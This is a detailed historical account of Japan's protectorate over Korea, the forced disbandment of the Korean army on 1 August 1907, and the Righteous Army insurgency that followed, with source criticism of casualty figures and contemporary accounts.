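# The disbandment of the Korean army and the Righteous Army uprising, 1907–1910

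## What was Japan's protectorate over Korea, and who were the Righteous Armies?

The Righteous Army uprising of 1907–1910 was a guerrilla war against Japanese control of Korea. Korea had been a Japanese protectorate since November 1905. The Korean emperor kept his throne and ministers, but Japan ran the country's foreign relations and, increasingly, its internal affairs. On 1 August 1907 Japan dissolved the Korean army. Part of the Seoul garrison fought back, and discharged soldiers joined volunteer bands known as Righteous Armies (*uibyeong*), which had already risen twice since 1895. Japanese soldiers and military police had largely suppressed the bands by August 1910, when Japan annexed Korea.

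### The treaty of 1905 and the Residency-General

Japan and Russia went to war in February 1904 over who would dominate Korea and Manchuria, and Japanese troops occupied Seoul almost immediately. That August, Korea agreed to hire a Japanese financial adviser and a foreign diplomatic adviser, both chosen by Japan. The *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1904*, in the World and Japan Database, required Korea to consult them on all financial matters and all important foreign affairs.

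In November 1905, after defeating Russia and seeking more control over Korea, Japan sent Itō Hirobumi, a four-time prime minister, to Seoul with a draft treaty. Emperor Gojong (Kojong in older spelling) refused it. The journalist Fred A. McKenzie described what followed in *Korea's Fight for Freedom* (1920), drawing partly on the account of a Korean minister who took part. Japanese troops paraded around the palace with field guns for days. On the evening of 17 November, soldiers with fixed bayonets entered the courtyard, and Itō arrived with General Hasegawa Yoshimichi, who commanded Japan's forces in Korea. The acting prime minister, Han Gyu-seol, rose to warn the emperor that his colleagues were weakening, but a Japanese legation secretary pushed him into a side room and threatened to kill him. The other ministers gave way in the early hours, and messengers took the seal of state from its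 keeper by force.

McKenzie openly sided with Korea by the time he published this. But Gojong had made the same complaint within days of the treaty, cabling his envoy in Washington that Japan had extorted it "at the point of the sword". The complaint did not help him. On 25 November the American secretary of state, Elihu Root, announced in *The Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Officers of the United States* (1905) that the United States had withdrawn its legation from Seoul and would deal with Tokyo instead.

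The treaty has five articles. In the English version that the Legation of Japan sent to Washington, *Agreement between the Governments of Japan and Korea* (1905), Japan takes control of Korea's external relations, places a Resident-General in Seoul "primarily" for diplomatic affairs, and promises to maintain the welfare and dignity of the Korean imperial house. Under the preamble, the arrangement lasts until Korea has "attained national strength", but the preamble does not specify how this would be judged or by whom. An accompanying declaration gives Japan's own "safety and repose" and the well-being of the Korean people as reasons, and adds that advice alone had failed.

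On paper, the protectorate covered only foreign policy, but Itō always read it more broadly. Before he left to take office as the first Resident-General in March 1906, he told Japan's Privy Council that the post also carried a duty to improve Korea's administration. JACAR, the Japanese state archive, notes in *Signing the second Korea-Japan Agreement* that the Resident-General "began to interfere in the internal affairs of Korea". He usually had a Japanese subordinate make decisions under a Korean official's name. McKenzie called Itō a dictator, though he also thought Itō sincerely meant well by the Koreans.

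Itō's deputy, Sone Arasuke, succeeded him as head of the Residency-General in June 1909. Terauchi Masatake, an army general who served as war minister in Tokyo throughout these years, took over in May 1910 and carried out the annexation.

### The abdication and the treaty of July 1907

Gojong kept trying to get out of the treaty. In the early summer of 1907 he secretly sent three envoys to the Second Peace Conference at The Hague to argue that he had never consented to it. The conference refused to hear them on the ground that Korea no longer had diplomatic standing. In Tokyo, Terauchi and the elder statesman Yamagata Aritomo saw an opportunity and favoured a new agreement that would remove the advisers and put Japanese in the main posts of the Korean government.

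The pressure on Gojong came through his own cabinet, whose members were by then chosen by the Resident-General rather than the emperor. Its head was Yi Wan-yong, prime minister from 1907 until annexation. According to McKenzie, the ministers settled their policy at the Residency-General and then went to the palace to demand that Gojong step down. He tried to make his son only a temporary stand-in by using a title that looked almost the same as the one for a full successor, but the trick failed. He abdicated at six in the morning on 19 July 1907, after an all-night conference. His son Sunjong, whom McKenzie saw at the coronation in August and thought feeble-minded, was the last emperor of Korea.

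Five days after the abdication, Itō and Yi Wan-yong signed a second treaty. Its terms, in the World and Japan Database's *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1907*, are much blunter than those of 1905:

- Korea may pass no law and take no important administrative measure without the Resident-General's prior assent.
- Korea needs his concurrence to appoint or dismiss any high official, or to hire any foreigner.
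- Korea must appoint the Japanese subjects he recommends as Korean officials.
- The courts become separate from ordinary administration.

The last article cancelled the 1904 clause on the financial adviser (which the published English text misdates to 1905). Japan had less need for advisers to Korean officials once Japanese nationals could hold those posts themselves. JACAR's *Signing the third Korea-Japan Agreement* describes the Korean government after this as having only "a nominal existence", and the article on prior assent is enough by itself to support that description.

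Japan already held a veto over Korean legislation and every senior appointment a week before the first disbanded soldier opened fire, but it did not yet have the means to enforce its will in the countryside. This timing matters for any argument about whether the uprising brought tighter Japanese control of Korea.

### The army, the gendarmes and the police

Japan relied on three rival forces to keep order in Korea. The Garrison Army, made up of regular Japanese troops, dated from March 1904 and by 1907 had been reduced to a single division on a peacetime footing. The gendarmerie (*kempeitai*), Japan's military police, had come to Korea in 1896 to guard the telegraph line between Seoul and Busan, and in 1906 it numbered only 284 men. The Korean civil police had about 2,700 Korean and 667 Japanese officers that year. The force formally belonged to the Korean government, but Japanese advisers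 had worked inside it since February 1905 and increasingly ran it.

In July 1904, during the war with Russia, the commander of the Japanese army in Korea proclaimed martial law along the railways and telegraph lines without consulting the Korean government. In November he extended the order to the whole country. Each town and village was responsible for the safety of the lines within its bounds. Anyone who damaged them, or sheltered someone who had, faced death, and the army paid informers. The Korean government protested that the trials were unfair and asked for its own officials to attend. The Japanese replied that it had no right to demand this. Between July 1904 and October 1905, courts-martial under the military police sentenced 257 Koreans and had 35 of them executed.

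Senior officers wanted to keep this system in peacetime. In November 1905 Hasegawa urged Itō to give the gendarmerie sole control of all police powers, at least for a transitional period. Itō refused because he distrusted the army's growing influence, worried about British and American opinion, and thought Japan could manage Korea more quietly from inside the Korean police. In 1906 he closed many gendarmerie posts, abolished the death penalty under martial law and recruited more civil police. McKenzie, a critic of the regime, thought the change "wholly for the good", because the gendarmes were known in the countryside for harsh and arbitrary conduct. The uprising reversed this change. From October 1907, under a new commander, Major General Akashi Motojirō, the gendarmerie grew into the main force against the insurgents.

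### The Righteous Armies before 1907

*Uibyeong* means roughly "righteous soldiers". Their model was the volunteer forces of the war of 1592–1598, when Japan invaded Korea and the royal army collapsed. Local scholars and retired officials raised these forces from among peasants and Buddhist monks without orders, though the court later recognised them. Later volunteers could therefore see themselves as loyal subjects doing what the state had failed to do.

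The first modern rising began after Japanese agents and soldiers murdered Gojong's queen on 8 October 1895. A decree soon ordered men to cut off their topknots, and McKenzie judged that this did Japan more harm among ordinary people than the murder had. Confucian scholars led the volunteer bands. At Cheongsong in the south-east, the townspeople chose Sim Seongji, a 66-year-old teacher who had twice declined government office, as their leader in an election, according to Asia Economy's *Commemoration Ceremony for National Resistance of Cheongsong Uibyeong Leader 'Soryu Sim Seongji'*. The GyeongGi Cultural Foundation's *Namhansanseong Fortress, the hub of the volunteer armies* cites a Japanese newspaper's count of about 1,600 volunteers at the mountain fortress of Namhansanseong, near Seoul. They beat off a company of Korean royal guards that the Japanese had sent. The rising lost its main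 purpose in 1896, when Gojong escaped to the Russian legation, withdrew the order on topknots and told the volunteers to go home.

The protectorate treaty set off the second rising. Min Jong-sik, a former official, led the largest band and seized the walled town of Hongju, now Hongseong, on 20 May 1906, according to Jo's report on the town's Uibyeong Day ceremony. Japanese troops retook it on 31 May and sent nine of his men to captivity on the Japanese island of Tsushima, according to Asia Economy's *Daejeon National Cemetery Selects Patriot Moon Seokhwan as August Hero*. The size of the battle is unknown. In a study of the Hongju Righteous Army tomb, Sung (2020) found estimates ranging from 200 to 5,000 insurgents, and from just over 80 to about 1,000 dead. Later figures for the uprising may also be unreliable, even when they look exact. Sung concluded that the bones in the town's memorial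 tomb probably belong to peasant rebels who died there in 1894.

Choe Ik-hyeon, a scholar in his seventies famous for his memorials to the throne, rose in the south-west that June. He gathered several hundred followers at a Confucian academy in Taein and marched through nearby counties collecting grain and weapons. It lasted a week. A local history from Suncheon City records the unkind remark that his men looked like students on their way to sit an examination. On 11 June, as Park (2023) recounts in *Choi Ik-hyun and Japan*, he refused an imperial order to disband, and Korean provincial troops surrounded him at Sunchang. Rather than fight other Koreans, he let them take him, with 13 companions. (Some historians give the Japanese army and gendarmerie the main credit for suppressing both risings.)

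In a telegram to Terauchi in July 1906, which Park summarises, Itō proposed to commute such prisoners' death sentences to life confinement under Japanese guard on Tsushima, since he did not trust the Korean government to carry out a sentence. His precedent was Britain's exile of the Egyptian nationalist Urabi Pasha to Ceylon. Choe refused food from the Japanese and died on the island on 30 December 1906.

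Choe achieved nothing as a soldier, but the Suncheon history credits his appeal with inspiring half a dozen further bands in the region. In it he wrote that men who owed the country a debt should not work out beforehand whether they would win. He also wanted them to turn on the Japanese only after punishing the Korean ministers who had accepted the treaty. Both ideas lasted, and so did the Japanese argument that small partisan risings justified keeping troops in Korea, which the Garrison Army's chief of staff was already making in 1905.

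The Korean army was hunting insurgents in June 1906, but in August 1907 its former soldiers began to join them.

### The Iljinhoe

The insurgents' Korean enemies included the Iljinhoe (Ilchinhoe or Il Chin Hoi in older works), a political society that appeared in 1904 and backed Japan in the war with Russia. McKenzie dismissed it as a Japanese creation whose members for a time received 50 sen a day from Japanese sources. The historian Yumi Moon gives a more complex account in *Populist Collaborators* (2013). Vipan Chandra, reviewing the book, accepts that the society was a genuine mass movement of between 100,000 and 500,000 members. It organised resistance to taxes, attacked corrupt officials and called for a national assembly. Some of its leaders came from the Independence Club, a reform society of the 1890s, and many of its provincial members from the Donghak, the religious movement behind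 the peasant rebellion of 1894.

Suh, in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe Studies* (2016), agrees about the reformist programme but doubts that it reveals much about the leaders' motives. She sees Song Byeong-jun and Yi Yong-gu as ambitious outsiders who used a foreign power to get past the aristocracy. She argues that the Righteous Armies targeted the Ilchinhoe because it had played a prominent part in dethroning Emperor Gojong, whom most Koreans saw as the embodiment of their independence. Many members left over the abdication, and more left when the leaders petitioned for union with Japan.

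The society gained very little from collaborating. According to Stanford University's summary of Moon's book, Japanese officials and the Korean elite both disliked the society's activism, and Japan ordered it to disband soon after annexation.

### Chronology, 1904–1910

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1904 | Japan goes to war with Russia and occupies Seoul |
| July 1904 | The Garrison Army proclaims martial law along railways and telegraph lines |
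| 22 August 1904 | Korea accepts financial and diplomatic advisers of Japan's choosing |
| September 1905 | Japan and Russia make peace |
| 17 November 1905 | Korean ministers sign the protectorate treaty under duress |
| March 1906 | Itō takes office as the first Resident-General |
| May–June 1906 | Min Jong-sik's and Choe Ik-hyeon's risings fail |
| 19 July 1907 | Gojong abdicates; Sunjong succeeds him |
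| 24 July 1907 | A new treaty puts Korea's internal administration under the Resident-General |
| 1 August 1907 | Japan disbands the Korean army; part of the Seoul garrison fights |
| October 1907 | Akashi takes command of the gendarmerie |
| June 1908 | The gendarmerie begins to recruit Korean auxiliaries |
| June 1909 | Sone succeeds Itō |
| September–October 1909 | Japanese troops sweep the south-west, the strongest remaining area of resistance |
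| 26 October 1909 | The Korean nationalist An Jung-geun kills Itō at Harbin, in Manchuria |
| December 1909 | The Iljinhoe petitions for union with Japan |
| May 1910 | Terauchi becomes Resident-General |
| June 1910 | Korea hands its police powers to Japan |
| 22 August 1910 | Yi Wan-yong and Terauchi sign the annexation treaty |

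## How was the Korean army disbanded, and why did part of it fight?

### The army in 1907

The army that Japan dissolved in August 1907 had between 7,000 and 9,000 men, though some accounts give 20,000 or 28,000. According to the history blog mystorage95, 28,000 was the army's official strength in 1902. By 1904, Japanese diplomats in Seoul thought its actual strength was only about 16,000.

The most detailed figures are in Fujimura Michio's *Japan's Annexation of Korea as Seen by a Former Korean Aide-de-Camp* (1972). It introduces the memoirs of Eo Dam, an officer who served Gojong at court and was also a valued contact of the Japanese army. By Fujimura's count, the army had 17,240 men in 1904, almost half of them in Seoul. In April 1905 Japan made Korea cut it by about half. After another reorganisation in April 1907, the capital had a mixed brigade of the Imperial Guard, with about 4,000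 men in two infantry regiments and smaller units of cavalry, artillery and engineers. Fujimura gives the eight battalions in the provinces 4,800 men, which is exactly 600 each and so is probably their nominal strength. Other counts come to fewer than 3,000.

The cut of 1905 shows that Japan was disarming Korea before the protectorate began. Yamagata reprimanded Hasegawa for the cut. In a letter of May 1905, which Fujimura quotes, Hasegawa answered that the cut was national policy, decided at a conference before the Japanese emperor that Yamagata had attended.

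### Official and unofficial reasons

The edict of 31 July 1907, issued in Sunjong's name, gave the official reasons for disbanding what remained of the army. It described the army as a force of "mercenaries" unfit for national defence, and stated that the government could spend the money better on material improvements. "Mercenaries" here meant men who enlisted for pay, unlike the conscripts in Japan's army. Under the edict, Korea would train officers first and form an efficient army later.

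This description was fair enough. A force of that size could not have defended Korea against either of its neighbours, and it was top-heavy, with 1,385 listed officers (though 666 of them held other posts and 169 were probationers). But the army was this small because Japan had halved it, and the promised new army never appeared.

George Trumbull Ladd, an American philosopher who had been Itō's guest in Seoul earlier that year, gave the unofficial reason in *In Korea with Marquis Ito* (1908). He wrote that the edict's reasons were all true but left out the most important one, which was that the army was a danger to public order and a likely tool for assassinating ministers. Ladd finished the book in Japan in September 1907 with help from Itō's staff, and had "no wish to deny the apologetic character of this book". It is a good guide to how the Residency-General saw the problem, but not to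 what Koreans thought.

Japan's fear of the army had some basis. On 19 July, the day of Gojong's abdication, angry crowds filled the streets around the palace. That afternoon soldiers from a Pyongyang unit, quartered near Jongno, a central street, broke into their own magazine. Soon after five o'clock about a hundred of them fired several volleys into a group of police. Ladd counts ten police officers killed and thirty or more wounded. The Pahiatua Herald's *Korea* (1907), a telegram from Seoul, gives a consistent total of forty Japanese casualties. Other accounts add about ten Japanese merchants. Some Korean troops also attacked the prison where the Japanese police had their headquarters, and a mob burned much of Yi Wan-yong's house.

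Ladd blames Gojong for the mutiny. He writes that there was "even proof" of a plot for the army to rise, kill the cabinet and rescue the old emperor, but he gives none. The government did arrest several courtiers and officers, including Eo Dam, for planning a coup.

Another was Im Jae-deok, a captain in charge of a Guard battalion. According to a Korean chronicle that Fujimura quotes, Im had the night watch at the palace on 17 July when the army minister, Yi Byeong-mu, told him to open the gates as soon as seventy gendarmes arrived. Im replied that the law forbade armed soldiers to enter the palace, and that he could not open the gates without the emperor's own command. He lost his commission, and on 25 July a military court sentenced him to eighty strokes. The government saw his refusal as part of a conspiracy, but other soldiers of the Guard could easily have thought he was punished for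 guarding the emperor.

By then Japan had decided the army's future, though the soldiers did not know it. The published treaty of 24 July, as reproduced by the World and Japan Database, does not mention the army, but an unpublished part dealt with the army, the courts and the police. Fujimura records that Japan demanded the dissolution of every unit except one infantry battalion, and JACAR treats the dissolution as part of the same agreement. An old version of Wikipedia's *Japan Korea Annexation Treaty of 1907* understates this, saying that the unpublished part placed the army under Japanese leadership. Even Ladd, despite his access, wrote only that an understanding about the dissolution "probably existed" between Itō and the Korean ministers.

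The mutiny of 19 July, when Korean soldiers fired on police in Jongno, probably does more to explain why Japan hurried to disband the Korean army than why it wanted to. Japan had already made shrinking the army its policy two years earlier.

### Ten days of preparation

Japan had good reason to keep the plan quiet because its troops in the capital were outnumbered. On 22 July Hasegawa had 2,800 men, according to a press telegram headed *The Korean Crisis*, while the Korean troops had 90,000 rounds of ammunition. For a garrison of 4,000, that was about 22 rounds each. The ammunition would not have lasted long, but it made a sudden announcement very risky. The small Japanese detachments guarding the two arsenals had orders to destroy the buildings if they could not hold them.

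Hasegawa first confined the Korean soldiers to their barracks, then waited for reinforcements. A telegram of 23 July, *The Crisis in Korea*, reports that most of the Korean troops were confined and that every Japanese soldier was needed to guard them. Two days later, three Japanese warships landed soldiers and sailors at Chemulpo, now Incheon, to march to Seoul, according to the Auckland Star's *The Korean Crisis* (1907). By 31 July, units of Japan's 12th Division had gone to Daegu and Pyongyang, and the 13th Division had concentrated in Seoul.

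Itō and Hasegawa, the two men in charge, did not get on. Itō, the Resident-General, was a civilian with the power to order the Garrison Army into action, and Hasegawa, its commander, had protested to Terauchi that only the Japanese emperor could command him. A compromise in 1906 left Itō with the power but allowed Hasegawa to act first and report afterwards in an emergency. Hasegawa was still complaining to Terauchi about Itō's attitude to the army on 2 July 1907, but the two men carried out the disbandment together.

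Meanwhile, Itō was reassuring the newspapers. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907) reported on 27 July that he had denied influencing the Korean court or government "in any way" over the abdication. On 29 July he denied that Japan was annexing Korea. He said Japan had formerly been an adviser, was now a director, and was proceeding slowly though steadily. The Taranaki Herald's *Korea and Japan* (1907) printed this under the heading "A fine distinction". The same news from Seoul, also printed in the Ashburton Guardian's *Korean Affairs* (1907), included a report that Itō was gradually disbanding the Korean army and replacing it with an equal number of Japanese.

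Newspaper readers in New Zealand could therefore learn of the disbandment on 30 July, two days before most of the Seoul garrison heard of it. Itō's denial was legally correct, since Korea kept its throne for three more years. Ladd, who admired Itō, wrote more frankly that the July treaty made Itō "the uncrowned king of Korea".

### The edict and Yi Wan-yong's request

Late on the night of 31 July, Sunjong issued the edict disbanding the army; Itō did not sign it himself. On Japanese instructions, Prime Minister Yi Wan-yong then wrote to Itō, asking him to use Japanese forces to prevent disturbances during the disbandment.

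This letter had a precedent. On the evening of 19 July, the Korean justice minister had brought Itō a message from Gojong, who denied that anyone had pressed him to step down and entrusted Itō with suppressing any violence that followed. Ladd prints the message as if it were an ordinary request. Japanese police and gendarmes used it as authority to take charge of Seoul, and the Japanese army set up four machine guns in front of the palace gate.

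Both times, Japan obtained a Korean document inviting its troops in. Formally, the emperor of Korea was reorganising his own army with the help of a friendly power, and any soldier who resisted was mutinying against him. But the treaty signed a week earlier required Itō's assent for such an edict, and the emperor would have lost his throne, as his father had, if he had refused to issue it.

### The morning of 1 August

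The senior officers of the Guard arrived at Hasegawa's residence in Seoul early on 1 August, and Yi Byeong-mu read them the edict. The South Korean reserve general Min Byung-don writes in *Disbanding the Korean Imperial Army* that they were angry but could do little, because the Japanese had surrounded them and were watching them. The officers returned to barracks with orders to bring their men, unarmed, to the training ground inside the East Gate by ten o'clock.

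In Min's account, the officers told the men they were going to do calisthenics. Ladd mentions no pretext but confirms that the soldiers had to leave their weapons behind. At the training ground, the vice-minister of the army, Han Jin-chang, announced the disbandment while Japanese troops stood around the field. Each non-commissioned officer received a gratuity of 80 won, and each private received 50 or 25 won depending on seniority. As they lined up for the money, they had to hand over their helmets, badges and bayonets. About 3,000 men accepted, according to a telegram of 2 August in the Wairarapa Age's *The Trouble in Korea* (1907).

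Two battalions never arrived. One was the 1st Battalion of the 1st Guard Regiment, whose barracks stood west of Namdaemun, the city's south gate. Major Park Seung-hwan (Pak in older works), aged 37, commanded it. In July Park had considered taking his men into the palace to restore Gojong, but decided against it because the emperor might be harmed. On 1 August he said he was ill and sent another officer, Kim Jae-heup, to Hasegawa's residence in his place.

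Kim came back with the news, and Park told his officers to return all the weapons to the armoury. Soon after eight o'clock, while a Japanese instructor was lining up the men to march off, Park shot himself. He left a note saying that he had failed to defend his country as a soldier and to show his loyalty as a subject.

The men began to weep and shout. They broke ranks, turned on the instructor, broke into the armoury and took back their rifles. The 1st Battalion of the 2nd Guard Regiment, in barracks nearby, heard what had happened and did the same. That regiment's commander had been dismissed a few days before.

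By about half past eight the mutineers had posted sentries and were firing from their barracks at any Japanese they could see. Others ran into the streets and shot at the Japanese officers leading the remaining Korean battalions to the training ground. Infantry from the Japanese 51st Regiment attacked the barracks, but heavy fire from the 2nd Regiment's battalion drove them back.

At around half past nine the Japanese set up machine guns on the wall at Namdaemun (two according to Ladd, three according to others) to cover a second advance. The infantry then fought its way in with grenades and bayonets. According to Ladd, the Japanese held both barracks by 10.50. In other accounts, Park's battalion held out until 11.40 or noon, when it ran out of ammunition and a bayonet charge from the rear ended the fight.

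Several accounts get the officers' ranks wrong. Ladd's narrative and Fujimura's record of Park's rank together show that he was a major in charge of a battalion, but the Wairarapa Age's telegram puts him in charge of a regiment, and Min puts him in charge of a company. Nam Sang-deok, who led the 2nd Regiment's men after the mutiny began and died that morning, was a junior officer, but some accounts call him a lieutenant general, a rank higher than anyone in the Guard brigade held.

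### Why only two battalions fought

By Ladd's own account, the Seoul troops who fought gave up a cash payment waiting for them across the city and held their barracks against regular infantry with machine guns for at least two hours. This counts against his description of the Seoul troops as "untrained rowdies" who cared mainly about their pay and an idle life. He admits that defeating them was "no easy matter". Even the Japanese spoke of Koreans with more respect for a few days afterwards.

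Many soldiers outside these two battalions shared their grievances. The whole Guard had watched Gojong fall, spent a week locked in barracks under Japanese watch, and seen its officers arrested or flogged. Park's death gave his own men a reason to act that morning, and they also had the means, because they were still beside their armoury when they found out what was happening.

The other battalions were already on the road without weapons, or standing in a field surrounded by Japanese troops. They may have been just as angry, and their obedience is little evidence that they accepted the edict. Min describes Park's men tearing up their gratuities when they heard of his death. The story is probably a legend, or about another unit, since Ladd lists their battalion among the two that never reached the place where officials were handing out the money.

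Disarming the soldiers before telling them of the disbandment worked for most of the brigade. The two battalions that fought would have had about 1,200 men at full strength, less than a third of the Seoul garrison.

### Counting the dead

The most detailed early count is in Hasegawa's official report, which Ladd reproduces. It lists 68 Koreans killed, 100 wounded and 516 captured, against three Japanese killed and 22 wounded. Some later histories give 70 Korean dead, and four dead and 40 wounded on the Japanese side. Like Hasegawa, they count 57 Korean enlisted men killed, but they count 13 officers instead of 11, so their figures may well be corrections of his report rather than a separate count. A conflict dataset at the University of Central Arkansas combines Hasegawa's Korean figure with the later Japanese one.

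| Source | Korean losses | Japanese losses | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa, in Ladd | 68 dead, 100 wounded, 516 captured | 3 dead, 22 wounded | Official report of the Garrison Army |
| Later histories | 70 dead | 4 dead, 40 wounded | Probably a revision of the official count |
| University of Central Arkansas | 68 dead | 4 dead | Secondary sources |
| Wairarapa Age | 60 dead or wounded | 40 dead or wounded | Press telegram sent the next day |
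| Min | Over 200 dead | Over 100 dead | No source given |

Min's figures are far out of line with the rest and can be set aside. As commander, Hasegawa had an obvious motive to play down his losses, and the press telegram suggests that his number of Japanese wounded is too low, but a hundred dead would have been much harder to hide in a capital full of foreign consuls, missionaries and reporters. The best-known of the Japanese dead was Captain Kajiwara, famous for killing 19 enemy soldiers in the war with Russia.

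If the two battalions were anywhere near full strength, the official figures also imply that around 500 men got away.

None of these counts includes civilians. Shells hit some during the fighting, and more suffered in the searches that followed, when Japanese troops went from house to house looking for fugitives. Hundreds of houses burned. One Korean soldier near the Little West Gate reportedly had more than twenty bayonet wounds. Some later writers think most of the Korean soldiers who died did so in the searches rather than in the battle, though the official report does not separate the two.

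That night gangs from the Japanese quarter went looking for anyone they took for a rebel. They beat and stabbed their victims, sometimes with dozens attacking one man, and killed a number of them. The Residency-General stopped this when it found out and had some of the offenders arrested.

Ladd's account of some of the same events is more damaging to the authorities. He writes that about thirty Japanese civilians offered to help the police and soldiers search for mutineers, and that the army accepted, which he calls a mistake. He says some of the civilians committed "excesses" in revenge for the police killed on 19 July. Ladd defends Japan almost everywhere else in the book, so this admission is probably reliable.

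Many of the wounded Koreans went to Severance Hospital, run by the missionary doctor Oliver Avison. Itō visited the wounded. The Japanese army later told Severance to transfer its patients to a Japanese hospital, and Avison remembered that both the soldiers and the Korean nurses were afraid.

Within two days the shops were busy again. Ladd was pleased that the people of Seoul had kept out of the fighting and took it as a hopeful sign for the protectorate. But they may also have kept quiet out of fear, since they had just watched machine guns fire from the city's south gate.

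### Wonju, Ganghwa and the provinces

Japanese officers then disbanded the provincial garrisons one at a time, starting with Bukcheong in the north-east on 3 August and finishing on 3 September. They used much the same method, disarming the men first and paying them afterwards. Most units gave in without a fight. But the news from Seoul travelled faster than the officers, so the Japanese lost the surprise that had worked so well on the Guard.

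The commander of the garrison at Wonju, in the hills east of Seoul, was Hong U-hyeong, who fled when he learned that his men planned to revolt. Min Geung-ho, a senior sergeant whom some accounts call an officer, took over. He led about 250 soldiers out with their weapons and fought the Japanese. Hong later returned with Japanese troops to disband what was left of his unit.

The garrison on Ganghwa, an island at the mouth of the Han River, was a detachment of the battalion at Suwon. Its soldiers defied their officers, opened the magazine, and killed the island's magistrate and several policemen. When a Japanese captain brought the gratuities, accompanied by troops and the Suwon commander, the mutineers fired on the party as it landed. They then withdrew behind the walls of Ganghwa town, where some 300 islanders joined them, and held out for a while before scattering.

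Ladd presents Ganghwa as typical of Korean revolts. He says the soldiers forced hundreds of townspeople to join them on pain of death, then ran away "when the real fighting began". This is hard to reconcile with the "somewhat stubborn resistance" he describes a few lines earlier. He also leaves out the politics. The dead magistrate, Jeong Gyeong-su, belonged to the Iljinhoe, and according to Korean accounts, members of a local patriotic society worked with the soldiers from the start. The mutineers may also have coerced people, but they were choosing their targets.

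Fujimura names the Wonju garrison and the Ganghwa detachment among the disbanded units that supplied many leaders of the Righteous Armies. The disbandment edict was meant to remove an armed body that might turn against the protectorate, and in Seoul it largely did. At Wonju and Ganghwa, trained soldiers whose barracks and officers had been known left with their rifles, and the Japanese would now have to search for them.

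### What Japan kept

Japan spared the 2nd Battalion of the 2nd Guard Regiment, which became the palace guard. The Korean army now had 745 officers and men, including those in the army ministry, the military school and the emperor's military staff. A cavalry unit of about 90 joined them in December. Only 112 of about 550 full-time officers kept their posts.

The edict had promised that officers would be trained first and a new national army formed later, and the officer school was the only part of that promise Japan had kept. In July 1909 Itō dismissed the school as child's play and proposed that Japan train Korea's officers instead. He added that a battalion of infantry and a company of cavalry hardly needed a ministry. Korea closed the school and the ministry that month and kept 75 officers.

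## Who joined the uprising after August 1907, and how was it organised?

In 1905 the Korean garrison at Wonju put down insurgents around Jipyeong and Yanggeun, in the hills east of Seoul. Two years later, soldiers from Wonju joined an insurgent army gathering in the same two districts. Kim Yong-chan (2011) points out this change in *The Political Conditions of Nation Formation in Modern Korea* and argues that a common enemy had made allies of old opponents.

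The volunteers needed the help. By one count, the band that held Hongju in 1906 had about 1,100 men, of whom 200 carried spears and 300 were unarmed Confucian scholars.

### Soldiers and hunters

By early September 1907, people in Seoul were hearing that officers of the old army were drilling volunteers into companies. Most bands now avoided the kind of siege that had destroyed Min Jong-sik's force at Hongju. According to McKenzie, they signalled to one another from mountaintops, kept away from Japanese columns and attacked undefended places. They wrecked a small station on the Busan railway and captured a store of rifles less than twenty miles from the capital. At Jecheon, south-east of Seoul, they attacked a small Japanese detachment from three sides at night and drove it out.

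McKenzie distrusted most reports of Korean victories, but he thought one was probably true because he heard it from so many separate people. In this story, 48 Japanese soldiers were escorting supplies through a narrow valley when Koreans rolled boulders onto them from the hilltops, then rushed down and killed the survivors.

The soldiers also supplied a new kind of leader. Min Geung-ho, the sergeant who had led the Wonju mutiny, commanded the best-known band in Gangwon, the mountainous province east of Seoul. Ji Hong-yun, a non-commissioned officer from the Ganghwa detachment, fought across Gyeonggi, the province around the capital, and Hwanghae, to its north-west. The Suncheon history names three more former soldiers who escaped from exile and became prominent in the bands of Jeolla, in the south-west.

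They could do less about weapons. Even the Seoul garrison had been short of ammunition, and the bands had no regular supply of it.

Besides the soldiers, most Koreans who knew how to shoot were professional hunters. Kim Yong-chan thinks they mattered more than the soldiers over the uprising as a whole. Hunters ranked below ordinary commoners, but villages depended on them for protection from tigers, and the state had called them up to fight a French expedition in 1866 and an American one in 1871. By 1876 it had about 30,000 enrolled. A reforming government later abolished the system. When the court revived it in 1896, Japanese diplomats suspected that the real aim was to keep hunters from joining the rebels.

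Tiger hunters' guns took so long to load that the hunters had only one shot, so they learned to get very close before firing. This made them dangerous in an ambush, but much less so once the other side fired back.

In Hamgyeong, in the far north-east, Japan's confiscation of guns drove hunters to join the uprising. The province had stayed quiet through three years of Japanese military policing. Then, in the autumn of 1907, the authorities began confiscating privately held guns to keep them from insurgents. Between 11 October and 30 November they seized 3,427 cannon, Western rifles and pistols across Korea, 3,144 of them in the Hamheung district of Hamgyeong. They also took 1,939 matchlocks in that district. Hunters needed their guns to make a living. In November, Hong Beom-do and Cha Do-seon led a rising in Hamgyeong, and Hong's band consisted mainly of hunters, with some peasants and mine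 workers. A later Japanese compilation lists the gun seizures among the causes of the rising, along with forced haircuts and bullying by the Iljinhoe. Hong's men fought about forty engagements before he withdrew to Manchuria in March 1910.

### McKenzie's meeting with the insurgents

McKenzie left Seoul in September 1907 to look for the Righteous Army, after the Residency-General refused him a passport. His 1920 book dates the journey to the autumn of 1906, before Japan disbanded the army, but *The Tragedy of Korea* (1908) correctly places it in 1907. He believed he was the only white man to travel through those districts during the fighting, so we have no independent check on much of what he saw.

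He found the insurgents at Yanggeun, which he spells Yan-gun. Six of them came into the garden where he was staying, lined up and saluted. They were between 18 and 26 years old. One still wore his army uniform and seemed to act as sergeant, another had a pair of military trousers, and three were labourers. None had leather boots, and their home-made cartridge belts were half full.

The six men had five kinds of gun, all rusty. They carried a muzzle-loader fired with a smouldering cord, two obsolete army rifles, a small sporting gun fit for a child, and a horse-pistol that took rifle cartridges. Later arrivals included a tiger hunter of about eighty. The next morning McKenzie photographed another group, some of them boys of 14 to 16.

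The men told McKenzie that forty Japanese had attacked two hundred of them that morning, and that they had killed four Japanese and lost two men. He went to the place the next day, and the villagers told him there had been about twenty Japanese, one of whom had a flesh wound in the arm. McKenzie believed the villagers. Korean claims of Japanese losses therefore call for caution, since these men seem to have exaggerated even though they were not trying to raise recruits.

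The rebels' officer had posted no sentries because, he explained, "every Korean man around watches for us." When McKenzie asked how the rebels were organised, it became clear that the separate bands had only the loosest ties with one another. The officer did not expect to win. He said they might have to die, but that this was better than living as slaves of Japan.

The commander for the whole district arrived later that night, furious that his subordinate had disobeyed orders by fighting while the commander was at home for a day on family business. He offered McKenzie five or ten thousand dollars, or whatever he asked, to buy guns and bring them in. McKenzie refused. The offer suggests that this band could raise money but had nowhere to buy guns.

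### Peasants

McKenzie thought the insurgents he met were mostly townsmen from Seoul. A year later most insurgents, or at least most of those who gave up, were peasants. Kim Yong-chan reproduces a breakdown of 2,227 men who surrendered in 1908, from a book by the historian Park Seong-su:

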